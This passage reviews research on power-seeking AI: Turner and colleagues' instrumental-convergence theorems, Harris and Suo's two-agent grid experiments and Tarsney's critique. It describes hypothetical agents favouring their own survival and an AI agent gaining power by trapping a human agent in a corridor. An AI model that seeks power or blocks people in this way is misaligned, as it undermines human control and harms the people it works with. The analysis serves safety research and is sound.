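The majority result counts every version of the reward equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to write a good reward. For example, a designer might reward a Pac-Man agent for eating dots. Most reshufflings of that reward would arbitrarily favor one arrangement of the maze over an almost identical one. A result that holds for most such rewards is therefore weak evidence about the next reward a designer will write.

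The general theorem replaces L and the two Rs with sets of states that an agent can remain in or cycle through forever. Suppose the set that one action leads to contains a copy of the set that another leads to, meaning that the states match up after relabelling, as L matches R1. If the two sets don't overlap with each other or with the remaining possibilities, the first action tends to be optimal for average reward.

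Turner and colleagues consider Pac-Man with the usual score removed. If a ghost is immediately to the player's left, moving left leads to a "game over" state that never changes. Moving elsewhere keeps thousands of other long-run outcomes within reach. Staying alive is therefore the better choice under most reward functions, including many unrelated to eating dots.

How far ahead the agent looks also matters. In the example with the fork, give every state, including the junction, an independent random reward, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. Let L be the reward at the dead end, J the reward at the junction and M the larger of the rewards at R1 and R2. After scaling the discounted totals, left is better when

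L > (1 − γ)J + γM

On average J is 1/2 and M is 2/3. Since L is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability that left is better is

1 − (1 − γ)/2 − 2γ/3 = 1/2 − γ/6

With γ at 0, the agent considers only the next state and is as likely to go left as right. With γ at 0.9, the probability that it goes left is 35%. This falls to one in three as γ approaches 1, so even the most far-sighted agent often has a goal for which the dead end is best.

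### Power and its limits

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average value that an optimal agent can obtain from it, taken over a range of reward functions. They leave out the reward of the state itself, because the agent can no longer influence it, and scale the result:

power of s = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of (best value from s − reward at s)

With the same random rewards, the dead end has a power of 1/2 and the junction 2/3. A state with three such choices would have 3/4, and one with n choices would have n/(n + 1). The second choice adds about 0.17 and the eleventh less than 0.01, so an agent uncertain of its goal would soon have little reason to work for another option.

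Optimal policies don't always move towards power. Turner and colleagues give an example where one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a power of 2/3. The move to the more powerful state is optimal for only a third of the random rewards, and the other move is optimal for two thirds. Similarly, a player who only needs to reach a nearby finish line wastes time by gathering wood first.

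The theorem is also not stated in terms of resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate them when γ is close to 1. To apply the theorem to wood, someone would have to show that having wood lets an agent reach a larger set of long-run outcomes of the form the theorem requires.

A trained agent also may not know about the options that an optimal policy would use. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe a state with an astronomical number of actions. One action leads to one final state, another leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third. An optimal policy can choose any of the three, but an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly find only the third.

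A second state offers only two outcomes, but half of the actions lead to each, so the agent quickly finds both. Under the random rewards used above, an optimal agent has a power of 3/4 in the first state and 2/3 in the second. The learning agent also has 2/3 in the second state but effectively only 1/2 in the first, so it does better to choose the second. Turner and colleagues compare this with a lottery, in which some policy would pick the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that a buyer has the power to win.

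A trained agent can also make the opposite mistake and seek options that its reward gives it no reason to seek, as when it collects keys out of habit. The theorem therefore can't replace the third and fourth tests. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over to policies that aren't optimal. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad challenges the broader use of instrumental convergence to argue that AI systems will seek power.

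### Two agents in a maze

Turner and colleagues leave open the question of when an agent that seeks power will take it from others. *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (Harris and Suo, 2022) studies this question with two agents in small grid worlds. Agent H stands for a human and agent A for a powerful AI system.

Harris and Suo first had agent H learn the best policy for each of many random rewards while agent A moved at random. They then froze H's policies and had A learn the best response to each one. The two agents' rewards were independent, which avoids the problem of mirrored goals in hide-and-seek.

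For every pair of positions, Harris and Suo calculated each agent's power by averaging over the random rewards. They then calculated the correlation between the two agents' power across positions. A correlation of −1 would mean that one agent's power always fell as the other's rose, and 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together.

One set of experiments used a 31-cell maze. At first the agents could occupy the same cell, which gave 961 pairs of positions. Harris and Suo then prohibited this, so one agent could block the other's way.

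| Discount factor γ | Correlation when agents can overlap | Correlation when they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative. Positions that gave one agent more power tended to give the other less, although the agents' goals were not opposed.

Blocking had opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted agents. Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) both had less power when they stood next to each other, because they blocked each other's moves. This gave them a shared reason to stay apart, and their interests conflicted slightly less. In one position with A beside it, H had a power of 0.680 when the two could overlap and 0.640 when they couldn't.

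With γ at 0.99, the AI agent could use the rule against the human agent. The AI agent's power was highest when the human agent was in a dead-end corridor and the AI agent was close enough to block the exit. The human agent had less power in that position. Harris and Suo noticed that signs of this option appeared rather abruptly somewhere above a γ of 0.9, but they didn't publish the data.

Blocking the corridor denies other agents the use of something, as locking the ramps does, but it was useful on average across unrelated goals. That makes it better evidence for convergence than a struggle over ramps. However, a corridor is space rather than a stock of resources, and power measures how useful a position would be over many goals, not how often an agent with one particular goal would go out of its way to block the corridor.

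The design itself also creates some of the conflict. Harris and Suo assigned a separate random reward to every pair of positions, so each time A moved, H faced a completely different set of rewards in the maze. If an agent only wanted to reach a coin, the coin's value wouldn't change whenever another agent moved. Frozen policies also favor A, because H can't learn to avoid being trapped.

A useful repeat of the experiment would give each agent rewards that depend only on its own position, let H keep learning, and check whether the negative correlation remained. With these rewards, the agents would not affect each other without contact, so any conflict in the version with blocking would come from blocking alone.

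The relationship between the two agents' power also depends on how closely their goals agree. When both agents had identical rewards, their power matched exactly. On a smaller grid of nine cells, the correlation between their power stayed negative until the correlation between their rewards reached about 0.2. That figure depends on how the experimenters mixed shared and independent rewards. Harris and Suo say their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples rather than a systematic investigation.

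### When power predicts behaviour

Tarsney drops several of the assumptions behind these results. The agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events, and cares only about the final outcome. It can assign any values to the outcomes, as long as they aren't all equal. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises their probability-weighted average.

Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goal by drawing the numbers at random, which treats all outcomes alike and rules out no goal in advance. A means is weakly convergent if such an agent is at least as likely to choose it as the alternative, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if the agent is practically certain to choose it.

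Tarsney defines an agent's power as the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. A choice is convergent in the strict sense if it allows everything that another choice does and more. It is convergent in the absolute sense if it extends that range in every direction, so that the agent can do at least a little better whatever its goal.

Money, energy and computing power might extend an agent's reach in this way. Tarsney warns that the connection is tenuous because it assumes that a resource helps with any goal. Gathering also usually rules out some outcomes that attacking would leave open. For example, a player who spends ten turns cutting wood can no longer win in five.

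An agent may still accept a loss or a risk for more power. Suppose it expects a value of 0.50 from its present position and 0.60 from a more powerful one, but trying to reach the more powerful position could fail and leave it with 0. It should try if the risk of failure is below one in six. The acceptable risk depends on the goal, so we can't tell from the fact that power is convergent whether a particular agent will accept a loss or risk to gain it.

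Often there isn't even an answer to which choice gives more power. Tarsney proves this with a choice between two kinds of influence. With four possible outcomes, the choice works like this:

- Protection lets the agent rule out one outcome. The other three then have a probability of 1/3 each.
- Promotion lets the agent raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2. The other three have 1/6 each.

An agent that is easy to please, with three outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, gets 1 from protection and 5/6 from promotion. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and three worth 0, gets 1/3 from protection and 1/2 from promotion. Which choice a random agent is more likely to make depends on which kind of agent is more common. Without knowing that, no measure of power can both rank every pair of situations and predict which one a random agent will tend to choose.

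In a strategy game, agents could use the same wood for walls, which resemble protection, or for a risky expedition, which resembles promotion. Observing which one they choose might reveal more about their goals than about a general tendency to seek power.

An agent is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because nothing else could serve any goal better. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, unless the agent can already expect a very good outcome or would lose too much by trying. Tarsney also notes that an agent might be averse to seeking power, in which case even a large gain might not be enough to make it try.

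Tarsney thinks convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting what agents will do in a world of many competitors, where nobody can come close to absolute power and seeking it is risky. Games can resemble either case. If one player can conquer the whole map, gathering the means to do so opens up almost every outcome the game allows. But a player with a modest goal and many strong rivals may do better to take only a little wood.
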